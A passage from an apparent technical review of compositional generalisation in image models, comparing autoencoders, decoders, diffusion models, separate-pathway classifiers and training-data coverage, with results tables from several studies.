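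Architecture does not explain the gap between the autoencoders and the convolutional model. Schott and colleagues took both designs from the same earlier study, so the autoencoders' encoders have essentially the same wiring as the convolutional model. The training differed, with labels shaping every layer of the convolutional model but only the small readout network on top of the frozen encoders. On dSprites with limited rotation, SlowVAE scored slightly higher than the convolutional model, although the difference is within the margin of error (58.9 ± 3.7 against 53.3 ± 10.4).

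Reconstructing the image did not consistently help either. PCL, which does not reconstruct images, did better than all three autoencoders on MPI3D and the original dSprites. It did worse than SlowVAE on dSprites with limited rotation, and far worse than all three autoencoders on the generated faces dataset (−7.0, against 43.7 to 53.9).

Schott and colleagues also tested whether the readout network caused the errors. They trained it on the same splits with a perfect code as input, made up of either the true factor values or those values with their signs flipped. R² was at least 0.996 on every split. This rules out the readout network as the cause only for codes that store one factor per number, where it does little more than copy its input. If a code mixes factors, the readout must learn to separate them, and it could fail to do so on new combinations. In either case, the encoders did not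 provide a cleanly separated code for the held-out images.

### Whether disentangled codes recombine better

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether autoencoders with more disentangled codes handle new combinations better. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), the group compared three classes of VAE on dSprites and Shapes3D and concluded that disentangled codes make a network easier to interpret but do not improve generalisation. Judged by their reconstructions, almost all the models failed on new combinations, regardless of how disentangled their codes were. The same group returned to these failures in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, summarise both papers as concluding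 that the ability to recombine factors can be largely independent of disentanglement.

Among studies that read factors from the code, by contrast, *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* reports a correlation between disentanglement and the correct classification of new combinations. Schott and colleagues also found a correlation, of 0.63, between disentanglement and R² across their datasets and splits, but its strength varied and it was not statistically significant for the composition split of Shapes3D.

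These findings are compatible, because a better separated code can make factors easier to read even if the decoder still fails to draw them in combination. A correlation among models that mostly fail also doesn't show that a perfectly separated code would be enough for a model to succeed.

### A decoder with a perfect code

Liang and colleagues tested a convolutional decoder on its own. It received a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate inputs, and had to draw a grey image with one blurred spot at that point. The training positions formed a square ring around a large block of held-out combinations. Every x and every y in the block also occurred in the ring.

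The decoder failed on most of the block. Given an unseen position, it drew several spots, each at a training position with the same x or the same y. Its output was close to the sum of two images, one for the requested x averaged over the training values of y, and one for the requested y averaged over the training values of x. Liang and colleagues found similar results with several ways of encoding the positions and with an MLP decoder.

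The additive models of Lippl and Stachenfeld make the same kind of error. A spot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, because a pixel is bright only if it lies on both. A network that can only add one contribution for x and one for y cannot compute that product.

Measurements inside the network showed that x and y, which were completely separate at the input, became more mixed from layer to layer. A decoder therefore doesn't necessarily process the parts of a disentangled code separately.

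Two changes solved the problem. The first gave each value of x and each value of y its own picture-sized grid of weights, and added penalties that pushed each grid towards a simple pattern such as a stripe. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on held-out ones.

Liang and colleagues' second change was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data, each showing one value of x or y alone. A decoder trained only on stripes drew crosses at the held-out positions, but including a small number of spots in the training set taught it to draw spots there instead. The number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width when using spots alone, but only in proportion to the width with stripes. This method requires pictures that show one factor in isolation, which do not exist for factors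 like size, since an object can't have a size without a shape.

### When theory guarantees that a decoder can recombine

A decoder is certain to recombine its inputs correctly if its form leaves it no other option. The simplest case is an *additive decoder*, which draws one picture for each part of the code and adds them up. Suppose one pixel has brightness 3 for a penguin in snow, 5 for a penguin in a desert and 4 for a camel in snow. For a camel in a desert, an additive decoder must give

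4 + 5 − 3 = 6

If real images are also formed by addition, this answer is right, although the decoder has never drawn that combination.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. According to the summary in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025), a model will also be right on unseen combinations if it combines its components in the same way as the process that generated the images, and if the training data show each component with enough variation in the others.

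*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) allows for parts that affect each other. It divides the code into *slots*, each a group of numbers that describes one concept, such as an animal or a background. The image is then

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + P(z)

where z₁ and z₂ are slots and P is a polynomial of limited degree that can multiply numbers from different slots. With two one-number slots, for example, P could be c z₁z₂. The coefficient c is the same for every combination, so a decoder that learns it from the training combinations also has the right value for the held-out ones.

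The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The real images come from a function of this form that is smooth and reversible, so that each image corresponds to only one set of slot values. Heavy overlap between objects can violate this, and complex shadows or reflections may not fit the formula.
- The decoder has the same form.
- The decoder has learned the training combinations correctly, with one concept in each slot.

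Under these assumptions, the decoder draws the right image for any combination of slot values that each occurred in training. The guarantee does not cover the spot task of Liang and colleagues if x and y are separate slots, because no polynomial of limited degree exactly reproduces the product of two blurred stripes. Shape and size probably have the same problem, since both determine the outline of one object. The theory suits objects and backgrounds better than the single-object factors in most of the image tests.

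### Why the guarantee does not extend to the encoder

An encoder has to reverse the process that produced the image. An autoencoder's loss trains the encoder to do this only on combinations in the training data, so it does not determine what the encoder does with an unseen combination, such as a camel in a desert if training included none. Even if the decoder could generate that image perfectly from the right code, the encoder may never produce that code.

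One might try to restrict the encoder's form as well. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, prove that this is much harder. In an additive decoder, changing one slot has the same effect on the image whatever the other slots contain. In mathematical terms, the mixed second derivatives are zero:

∂²f / ∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

A researcher can build this condition into the network or add a penalty for breaking it. The condition can also cover held-out combinations, because their codes are new pairings of known slot values.

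No comparable condition on the encoder holds for every image. Brady and colleagues show that if an image has at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of code values, the encoder's first and second derivatives at a given image can be almost anything. For ten code values, the threshold is 1,000 pixel values, far fewer than a small colour photograph has. Some structure remains, but only along the surface that the possible images form within the space of all pixel patterns. Imposing that structure on held-out combinations would require knowing the surface's shape where there are no training images.

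They also prove that a family of encoders that can invert every additive decoder, and is closed under addition, can approximate practically any function and so would provide no useful bias. This applies to kernel models, readouts on fixed features and some infinitely wide networks, but not directly to networks of a fixed size.

Encoders may still be able to recombine factors. Convolution, for example, gives an encoder a useful bias for position because researchers know in advance how moving an object changes the pixels. They have no equally simple description of how a new background changes the pixels in a picture of an animal.

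The encoder's task is also much easier when each pixel depends on only one slot, which is the case if objects never overlap or affect each other's appearance. The encoder then only has to assign each pixel to an object.

### Inverting a decoder compared with a plain encoder

Brady and colleagues tested these ideas on 43,520 realistic computer-generated images, each showing two animals from 32 categories on one of ten backgrounds. Their encoders were vision transformers followed by a module that sorts their output into three slots. This module was either an ordinary transformer or Slot Attention, which makes the slots compete for parts of the image. An answer counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right.

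The table gives accuracy (%) on held-out combinations for encoders trained from scratch. On familiar combinations, all of them reached at least 99.8%.

| Held-out pairs | Slot Attention, trained on labels | Transformer, trained on labels | Transformer, trained as part of a VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 0.002 | 0.008 | 7.9 |
| animal and texture | 53.2 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| animal and animal | 98.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

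The last row fits the theory, because the two animals never overlap in these images. The first row shows an almost complete failure, since 0.002% of 32,000 test images is less than one correct image per run. However, the measure is strict, because an encoder that always identified the animals correctly but predicted a background it had seen with them would also score zero.

Brady and colleagues then used the VAE's decoder to correct its encoder, in two ways:

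- *Search* starts from the encoder's code for a test image and adjusts it over several hundred steps until the decoder's picture matches the image.
- *Replay* takes slots from different training images, has the decoder draw the new combinations, and trains the encoder to recover the slots from those drawings. The method comes from Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*.

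On held-out pairs of animal and background, replay raised accuracy from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search raised it further. Search also improved accuracy on textures, but replay could not, because an animal and its texture share a slot and the decoder cannot swap one without the other.

Replay did not change the encoder's architecture, so the architecture had not prevented it from handling the held-out pairs. The encoder had lacked training examples, which the decoder could supply without new photographs. The label-trained encoders in the table had no such extra examples, so the table compares training methods as well as designs.

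The decoder's exact form mattered less than the theory might suggest. The standard version penalised pixels for drawing on more than one slot, but a more flexible version without the penalty still reached 78.5% after replay. Slots may matter more. Brady and colleagues also trained a convolutional autoencoder with a single undivided code. Its accuracy before search was similar to the slot-based model's, but it gained much less from 750 steps of search. However, the two models also differed in architecture, since the slot-based one was built from transformers.

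The gains require a lot of computation. Adding the decoder raised the time per training step from about 55 to 366 milliseconds. A search of 750 steps, at 215 milliseconds each, takes about 160 seconds for a batch of 32 images, or five seconds per image.

### Convolutional diffusion models and local patches

In a diffusion model, the network that removes the noise is often a U-Net, a convolutional encoder-decoder. Its first half shrinks the image in stages and its second half enlarges it again. Direct links carry fine detail from the first half to the second, so the image does not have to pass through a narrow code.

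A denoising model that fitted its training data perfectly would never generate anything new. Its best guess at the clean image is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the source of the noisy image. As the noise decreases, a single training image receives almost all the weight, and the model ends up reproducing it.

*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how these models generate new images instead of reproducing their training images. A convolutional network with small filters estimates each part of the picture from a limited neighbourhood (locality) and treats every position alike (equivariance). It can therefore match one corner to a patch of one training image and another corner to a patch of a different one, producing a new mosaic of familiar patches. In this account, the model can generate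 new images because it fails to fit the training data perfectly, and its architecture determines what form those images take.

This mechanism should help with factors that occupy different parts of the picture, such as hair colour and a smile. It helps less when two factors determine the same pixels, as shape and size do. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which convolutional diffusion models had to draw a spot at an unseen position and instead drew several, much like the decoder with separate inputs for x and y.

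*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) extends the argument to models that generate images to match a request. It proves that a formal version of correct recombination is equivalent to a kind of locality in which each part of the image depends on only a few pixels and a few of the requested factors.

### Continuous and categorical training objectives

Farid and colleagues compared image generators that were all transformers, so their results concern the training objective more than convolution. Most of these models work on a compressed version of the image, a grid of *tokens*. The tokens can be lists of continuous numbers or entries from a fixed codebook. The study moved from one design to another in small steps:

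| Model | Fills in hidden parts of the image | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | yes | an entry in the codebook |
| GIVT | yes | continuous numbers, as a mixture of bell curves |
| MAR | yes | continuous numbers, by removing noise |
| DiT | no | continuous numbers, by removing noise |

The main test used flat objects with two possible shapes, colours and sizes. Training included four of the eight combinations, arranged as in the c = 1 split from the earlier example with cubes and balls. Three of the four held-out combinations differ from their nearest training combination in one factor, and the fourth differs in two. Separate classifiers checked whether each generated image had the requested shape, colour and size.

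The largest improvement came with the step from MaskGIT to GIVT, when the output changed from codebook entries to continuous numbers. The later steps made less difference. DiT also recombined factors about equally well whether its tokenizer, the network that compresses the images, had been trained with or without a codebook.

The next table gives the percentage of correct images. The last two models generate one token at a time in a fixed order.

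| Model | How the request describes the image | Familiar | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | exact factor values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT | text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT | text, with some factors left out in training | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | exact factor values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT | text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | text, with some factors left out in training | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |
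| Token by token, codebook | exact factor values | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Token by token, continuous | exact factor values | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |

MaskGIT drew the correct combination of three values only 0.7% of the time, whereas choosing them at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Changing its depth, learning rate, batch size and training time did not solve the problem.

Farid and colleagues conclude that continuous objectives are a primary cause of successful recombination, but they can only speculate about why. One relevant difference is that a categorical objective treats all wrong codebook entries as equally wrong, however similar they are to the right one, whereas a continuous objective penalises close answers less than distant ones. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the objective, because the continuous models also received continuous numbers as input, while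 MaskGIT received codebook entries.

A continuous objective was not sufficient either. With text prompts, DiT scored 48.4% on the hardest combination when the training descriptions were complete, but only 1.6% when they omitted some factors, about as low as MaskGIT. The model then has to infer the missing factors from the images, as autoencoders trained without labels must.

DiT succeeded when given exact factor values, whereas the decoder that Liang and colleagues tested failed despite also receiving a perfect description. The tasks were very different, though. DiT had to combine three factors with two broad values each, while the other decoder had to place a spot precisely within a large untested block.

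The advantage of continuous objectives was less clear on photographs of faces. Farid and colleagues generated 100 images of a held-out combination of gender, hair colour and smile, and found the most similar real photograph for each. That photograph showed the right combination for 27% of DiT's images and 21% of MaskGIT's, but with so few images the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when they used the five most similar photographs (36% against 16%). On driving videos with held-out combinations of time of day and turning direction, the continuous version of one model scored 47% and 43%, compared with 18% and 14% for the categorical version.

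MaskGIT recovered part of the lost ability when it was given a second, continuous objective: predicting its own internal activity for hidden parts of the image. When Farid and colleagues switched off the units most involved in colour, the modified network's accuracy fell by 38 points on combinations that differed in colour but by only 5 on those that differed in shape. The original MaskGIT's accuracy fell by 18 and 15 points respectively. The new objective had led the same architecture to handle colour and shape with largely separate sets of units.

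## Giving each factor its own pathway through the network

A separate-pathway model has the division between factors built in, whereas the modified MaskGIT learned it during training. In two studies, separate-pathway models labelled held-out combinations much better than single networks built from the same components. However, a pathway may still respond to the other factors, and the approach works only with labels for each factor.

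### The forward and backward pass

Suppose a network has to name an object's shape and colour. A single shared network h turns the image x into one code z, and two small output layers, or *heads*, read the answers from it:

z = h(x), shape = g₁(z), colour = g₂(z)

A separate-pathway model computes two codes:

z₁ = h₁(x), z₂ = h₂(x), shape = g₁(z₁), colour = g₂(z₂)

Both pathways receive the whole image, so the shape pathway still has access to the colours.

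The backward pass works out how each weight should change to reduce the loss. In both designs, the total loss is the shape loss plus the colour loss. In the shared network, both losses affect every weight in h. If the shape loss would raise a weight by 0.3 and the colour loss would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1. In the separate-pathway model, h₁ does not influence the colour answer, so the colour loss does not affect its weights, and the same weight would rise by 0.3. Training this model is essentially training two ordinary networks side by side, one on shape labels and one on colour labels.

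The extra pathways do not restrict what the model can compute. Copying h into both pathways would give the same answers as the shared network, including the same errors on held-out combinations. Separation is therefore a soft bias that affects only which solution training reaches.

Separate pathways also help only if training changes the hidden layers. In the kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse, the features are fixed and each head has its own weights, so the heads of a shared network already train independently and splitting the network would bring no benefit.

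### Separate networks for category and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional models from scratch to identify an object's category and the viewpoint it is seen from. For the handwritten digits, "viewpoint" means position or size. Their study, *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

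| Dataset | Images | Categories × viewpoints | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | realistic renderings of cars in city streets | 5 × 5 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | digits in nine positions | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | digits in nine sizes | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |

In the test set, each category and each viewpoint appears in one held-out combination, which gives 6 of the 36 combinations in iLab-2M. With only two factors, the similarity index c is 1. The score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network with 90% on category and 40% on viewpoint gets 60%. This is more lenient than exact match, which could not exceed 40% here.

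In the *Shared* design, one ResNet-18 processes the image for both category and viewpoint recognition, and only the final fully connected layers are separate. In the *Separate* design, the two tasks share no layers. On new images of familiar combinations, Shared did as well as Separate or slightly better. On held-out combinations, Separate did much better on all four datasets, and for category and viewpoint individually. The study plots these accuracies without listing exact figures.

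Separate also outperformed Shared with four other convolutional designs, including DenseNet and Inception, and with different numbers of training images. Three intermediate versions shared the first one, two or three blocks of the ResNet-18 before branching, and accuracy on held-out combinations fell gradually as more blocks were shared. Madan and colleagues tried several weightings of the two losses for the Shared network and kept the best, so poor weighting is unlikely to explain its lower scores.

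A Separate model has twice as many units as a Shared one, which might give it an unfair advantage. To test this, Madan and colleagues made the Shared layers four times as wide and the Separate layers a quarter of their normal width. The Separate model then had one eighth as many units as the Shared one and roughly 1/128 as many parameters, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths. It still did substantially better on held-out combinations of car and viewpoint.

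Generalisation also depends on the architecture within each pathway. On MNIST-Position, removing the ResNet-18's final pooling step reduced its recognition of digits in held-out positions to the baseline level. Pooling makes the category output less dependent on position, which separating the pathways does not do on its own.

### Selective and invariant units

Madan and colleagues explain the advantage by the behaviour of individual units in the last convolutional layer. A unit is *selective* if it responds more to one category than to the others, and *invariant* if its response to that category stays the same across viewpoints. They first scale each unit's average responses to lie between 0 and 1, then calculate

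selectivity S = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

specialisation = √(S × I)

Here a is the average response to the preferred category, and b is the average response to the other categories. The highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred category across viewpoints. For viewpoint units, category and viewpoint swap roles.

A unit with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. If its responses to the preferred car range from 0.8 to 1 across viewpoints, its invariance and specialisation are also 0.8. A unit that responds only to a Ford Thunderbird seen from the front cannot help to recognise the same car from the side. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is 0.

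In the Shared networks, about half the units became category units and half viewpoint units. In the Separate networks, every unit specialised in its pathway's task, and the typical specialisation score was higher. On Biased-Cars, the difference was larger for invariance than for selectivity. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to preserve information about both factors in the same layers, while a separate pathway can discard information its task does not need.

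The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as they acknowledge. The scores also appear to use responses to all combinations, including held-out ones. A unit whose response collapses on a held-out combination would then count as less invariant, so the measure itself would produce some of the correlation between specialisation and accuracy.

Training a shared network may also favour features that respond to whole combinations of factors. A feature that responds only to large hearts can reduce both the shape loss and the size loss in a shared network, so both losses strengthen it, whereas in a separate pathway only one loss does. Neither study tested this.

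### The explicitly disentangled model

ED, the separate-pathway model of Camposampiero and colleagues, has one ResNet-18 per factor, with three on I-RAVEN and six on MPI3D. It modifies the Separate design, although they call that design the "Shared Architecture" in the main text of their paper. The table gives exact match (%) at c = 1.

| Dataset | One ResNet-18 | Best single network | ED |
|---|---|---|---|
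| dSprites | 21.4 | 56.1 (DenseNet-121) | 61.3 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 44.9 (ConvNeXt-small) | 76.1 |
| Shapes3D | 85.5 | 88.5 (ConvNeXt-base) | 96.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 40.4 (DenseNet-161) | 46.7 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 57.9 (DenseNet-161) | 70.8 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 39.4 (ResNet-152) | 54.0 |

ED's average lead is 31 points over a single ResNet-18 and 13 points over the best single network on each dataset. Camposampiero and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.38% over ConvNeXt, which they call the strongest baseline. They don't state which scores they averaged, but on the c = 1 scores ED leads ConvNeXt-base by about 24 points. ConvNeXts are the best single networks on only two of the six datasets, so comparing ED with ConvNeXt overstates its lead over the strongest alternatives.

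ED's lead is least certain on dSprites. ED is only five points ahead of DenseNet-121, whose standard error is 13.5 points. On Cars3D the lead is clearer but small, and ED still gets more than half the test images wrong.

On easier splits, ED's advantage depends on how much room there is for improvement. At c = 2 on I-RAVEN, ED scored 96.2%, compared with 17.5% for a single ResNet-18. At c = 3 on dSprites, where most convolutional models already did well, ED's 97.2% was slightly below the single ResNet-18's 97.9%.

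ED averaged 84% on held-out pairs of shape and size in dSprites, where most single networks scored 0%, but with a standard error of 15.7 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, four of the five runs must have been almost perfect and one must have scored only about 21%. Separation made a general solution much more likely but did not guarantee one.

### The order of values in the readout

Unlike a standard ResNet-18, ED has separate pathways, and its heads also have built-in information about which values of a factor are close to each other. An ordinary classifier would have to learn this information.

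An ordinary classifier has independent weights for each possible answer, so nothing in its design makes size 3 more similar to size 4 than to size 8. ED instead has a fixed list of vectors, one for each value of a factor. Camposampiero and colleagues draw a random vector and combine it with itself once for value 1, twice for value 2, and so on. Neighbouring values therefore have similar vectors, and the similarity falls roughly along a bell curve as the values move apart. The pathway outputs a vector, and the answer is the value whose listed vector is closest to it in direction.

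The designer chooses the width of the bell curve for each factor. Camposampiero and colleagues use a wide curve for ordered factors such as size, and a narrow one for factors such as type, where neighbouring numbers have no special relationship. The designer therefore supplies knowledge about the factors that is unrelated to keeping the pathways apart.

They also tested ED with ordinary linear heads. On most datasets the difference was marginal, so the readout cannot explain ED's large leads there. The fixed vectors made the results slightly worse on MPI3D but helped significantly on dSprites. The single networks did not have this readout, so ED's narrow lead on dSprites is weak evidence for separation.

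### Separating only the first layer

A full network for each factor becomes expensive as the number of factors grows. *Attribute Invariant Networks* (AINs), also from Camposampiero and colleagues, keep most of the weights in common. The answer for factor i is

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(x)))

where hᵢ is a first layer for that factor, m is a body with the same weights for all factors, and gᵢ is a separate head. The tested version has the structure of a ResNet-18, with a separate first convolutional layer for each factor.

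The body runs once per factor, on the output of that factor's first layer. The codes for shape and colour therefore never mix, even though the same weights produce both. If all the first layers were identical, every head would receive the same code, as in a single network.

The table compares exact match (%) at c = 1. The last column shows the AIN's gain over a single ResNet-18 as a share of ED's gain.

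| Dataset | One ResNet-18 | AIN | ED | Share of ED's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 85% |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 78% |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 43% |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 101% |

The AIN's reported average gain over ResNet-18 is 23.43 points. If this average covers all six datasets, the AIN gained an average of about 17 points on dSprites and Shapes3D.

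These results suggest that keeping the codes separate accounts for much of ED's advantage, even when most weights are shared. This fits Madan and colleagues' explanation, since no unit has to represent two factors in the same code. Fully separate weights still helped considerably on MPI3D, which has the most factors.

Camposampiero and colleagues report a parameter overhead of 6.4% to 16% for AINs and 300% to 600% for ED. The ED figure seems to be its total size relative to one ResNet-18, since three to six copies of a network add only 200% to 500% to the original. AINs are far smaller either way, but they save little computation because the body still processes each image three to six times.

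Most of AIN's additional parameters must be outside the separate first layers, probably in the heads. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and its first layer has fewer than 10,000 weights for colour images, so several extra first layers would add less than 1%. Comparing AIN with a ResNet-18 that has a shared first layer and the same heads would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from separating the first layer.

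### What the gradient theorem proves

An answer is *attribute invariant* if it does not change when another factor changes. For example, the shape answer for a cube should be the same whether the cube is red or blue. Camposampiero and colleagues support their design with a theorem about gradients, which are the training signals that the losses send back to the weights. It has two parts:

- The loss for one factor sends no gradient to another factor's first layer.
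- The gradient that a first layer receives from its own factor's loss changes whenever that factor changes in the image.

The first part is true because the shape answer does not pass through the first layer for colour. This follows from the wiring alone, so it would hold even if the images were random noise. It applies only to the first layers. In an AIN, the colour loss changes the weights of the shared body, which affect the next gradient that the first layer for shape receives. Only ED fully isolates the pathways from each other's losses.

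The second part does not hold in every case. Its proof relies on the correct label changing with the factor, but different labels do not always produce different gradients. For example, units that turn negative numbers into zero can block the gradient for both images. The definition also counts leaving the image unchanged as a transformation, and in that case the two gradients are identical.

Even if both parts were always true, the answers might not be attribute invariant. The theorem does not cover how the shape loss affects the shape pathway when the *colour* changes. That pathway also receives the colours, and using them lowers its loss if they help to predict shape.

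In the c = 1 split from the earlier example with cubes and balls, every blue object in the training set is a ball, and so is every small object. A shape pathway could therefore use blue and small as evidence for "ball" without making any training errors, and then mislabel the small blue cube. Such correlations occur in every split at c = 1, because a training item with one reserved value cannot have another.

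ED's results show that isolated pathways do not always become invariant to the other factors. On dSprites, ED identified every factor correctly in all new images of familiar combinations, but in only 61.3% of images of held-out combinations. If each pathway had ignored the other factors, it would have been equally accurate on both. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees complete independence between factors.

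### Wiring, size and labels

ED has several times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 on which it is based, but size is unlikely to explain its lead. On I-RAVEN, ED's three networks have about 34 million parameters in total. ResNet-101 has 43.5 million and scored 34.1%, less than half of ED's 76.1%. The AIN results and Madan and colleagues' width experiments also count against size as the explanation.

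A more serious limitation is that a designer has to know in advance which factors matter and have labels for each of them. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this requirement on MPI3D by removing the labels for colour and horizontal position, and by making two labels wrong in 10% of the training images. At c = 1, ED scored 71.1%, the AIN 46.8% and ResNet-50 38.1%, so separation still helped with imperfect labels and unlabelled variation. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the original task, because the networks no longer had to predict two of the factors. The test was also only partial, since the remaining factors still had their own labels.

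The single networks in these comparisons were trained on the same factor labels as ED, with a separate head for each factor. Labels alone therefore cannot explain why ED did better. Separating the pathways has an effect of its own, and in this sense it is an architectural prior.

Separate pathways differ from convolution, though, because their wiring contains no information about shape or colour. A convolutional layer's translation equivariance does not depend on the labels, whereas two identical pathways become a shape pathway and a colour pathway only because one receives the shape loss and the other the colour loss. If both pathways fed into a single output trained on whole-object names, such as "red cube", the loss would train them both on the same task, and nothing in the wiring would assign shape to one and colour to the other.

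## How the variety of training combinations changes the effect of architecture

Most of the comparisons so far kept the training combinations fixed and changed the network. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh instead trained the same convolutional model, a ResNet-50, on different selections of combinations. The model performed at chance on held-out combinations when it was trained on few, and got more than 90% of them right on most datasets when it was trained on many. These results clearly show that *coverage*, the share of possible combinations that occur in training, matters. They also give some support to the view that coverage matters more than architecture, but this evidence is weaker because the experiments hardly varied the architecture.

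### The (n, k) grid

Uselis and colleagues label two factors at a time and give each of them n values, so the possible combinations form an n × n grid. Each value occurs in k training combinations. Training therefore includes nk cells of the grid, and the other n(n − k) cells form the test. With n = 4 and k = 2, training includes 8 of the 16 cells:

| | cube | ball | cone | ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
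| red | training | training | test | test |
| blue | test | training | training | test |
| green | test | test | training | training |
| yellow | training | test | test | training |

Other properties, such as position or background, vary freely and have no labels. An experimenter can therefore add thousands of pictures of red cubes without adding a new combination of factors. With only two factors, the similarity index c is always 1. The score is the average accuracy on the two factors, which is more lenient than exact match.

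### More images, more values and more combinations

On the smallest grids (n = 3, k = 2), the ResNet-50 was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but did much worse on held-out ones. The drop varied by factor: accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 points on coloured handwritten digits, but in every dataset accuracy on at least one factor fell by no more than 17 points.

Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on Shapes3D and the coloured digits, and to as many as 120,000 on two other datasets. Accuracy on held-out combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. However, these runs used k = 1, so each colour occurred with only one shape. A network could then predict shape from colour without making any training errors, however many images of the same combinations were added. More images also did not help on MPI3D with k = 2, which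 is better evidence because colour no longer determines shape there.

With 60,000 training images of ten digits in ten colours, accuracy on held-out combinations rose from 66.0% at k = 4 to 95.1% at k = 8. One likely reason is that colour becomes less useful as a shortcut for predicting shape. Each colour appears with k shapes in training, so knowing the colour identifies the shape at k = 1 but rules out only two of the ten at k = 8. Adding images of the same combinations doesn't make the shortcut less useful.

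Accuracy also rose with n. In one set of experiments k was always n − 1, so the share of the grid used in training rose from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10. But larger grids also led to better results when k was fixed, even though training then covered a smaller share of the grid. The shortcut argument cannot explain this, since colour rules out more shapes when n is larger. Having more values to tell apart may favour learning separate features for each factor over memorising pairs, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

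Uselis and colleagues also trained vision transformers from scratch, varying the depth, width, patch size and learning rate, and concluded that the transformers did no better than the ResNet-50. The table shows average accuracy (%) on held-out combinations. FSprites is their own dataset of irregular drawn shapes.

| Dataset | k out of n | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
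| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not listed | 57.3 |

The first row contradicts their conclusion, although the five-point lead is reported without a margin of error and may be due to chance. In the third row, two architectures differ by 14 points when trained on nearly the whole grid.

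### Three phases of feature learning

A network can fail on a held-out combination because its features lack the necessary information, or because its output layer misreads them. To distinguish the two, Uselis and colleagues trained a new linear readout on the network's features, this time using images of every combination. They also measured how closely each combination's code matched the sum of one vector for each of its two values. They describe three phases:

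| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of the new readout | Additive structure | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | little or none | chance |
| about 25% to 75% | about 100% | starting to appear | 60% to 80% |
| over 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are approximate, and the paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10%. In that phase the features contain both factors, but the output layer was trained only on the familiar combinations and often gets the others wrong.

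Additive structure and accuracy are correlated, but both rise with coverage, so the correlation does not show that additive structure improves accuracy. The R² is also calculated over all combinations, so when more than 75% of them were in training, a high value mostly describes codes that the network had learned directly.

### Linearly factored representations

A representation is *linearly factored* if a combination's code is the sum of one vector per factor value. For colour and shape,

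code(red cube) = u(red) + v(cube)

Changing the cube to a ball then adds the same vector, v(ball) − v(cube), whatever the colour. The vectors are averages over the unlabelled properties, so two pictures of red cubes can still have different codes.

Uselis and colleagues prove that with such a representation, two training combinations per value can be enough for a linear classifier to get every held-out combination right, however large the grid is. In the 4 × 4 grid, training never includes a red cone, but its code follows from three combinations that it does include:

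code(red ball) − code(blue ball) + code(blue cone)
= [u(red) + v(ball)] − [u(blue) + v(ball)] + [u(blue) + v(cone)]
= u(red) + v(cone)

The code for a red ring follows in the same way from the codes for a red cube, a yellow cube and a yellow ring. All eight held-out codes can be derived through chains of three training cells. Once every code is known, one can build a classifier that separates the colours and another that separates the shapes.

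The chains get longer on larger grids. With n = 10 and k = 2, predicting the most remote held-out cells requires nine training cells, so small departures from additivity can build up.

### Conditions for the theorem

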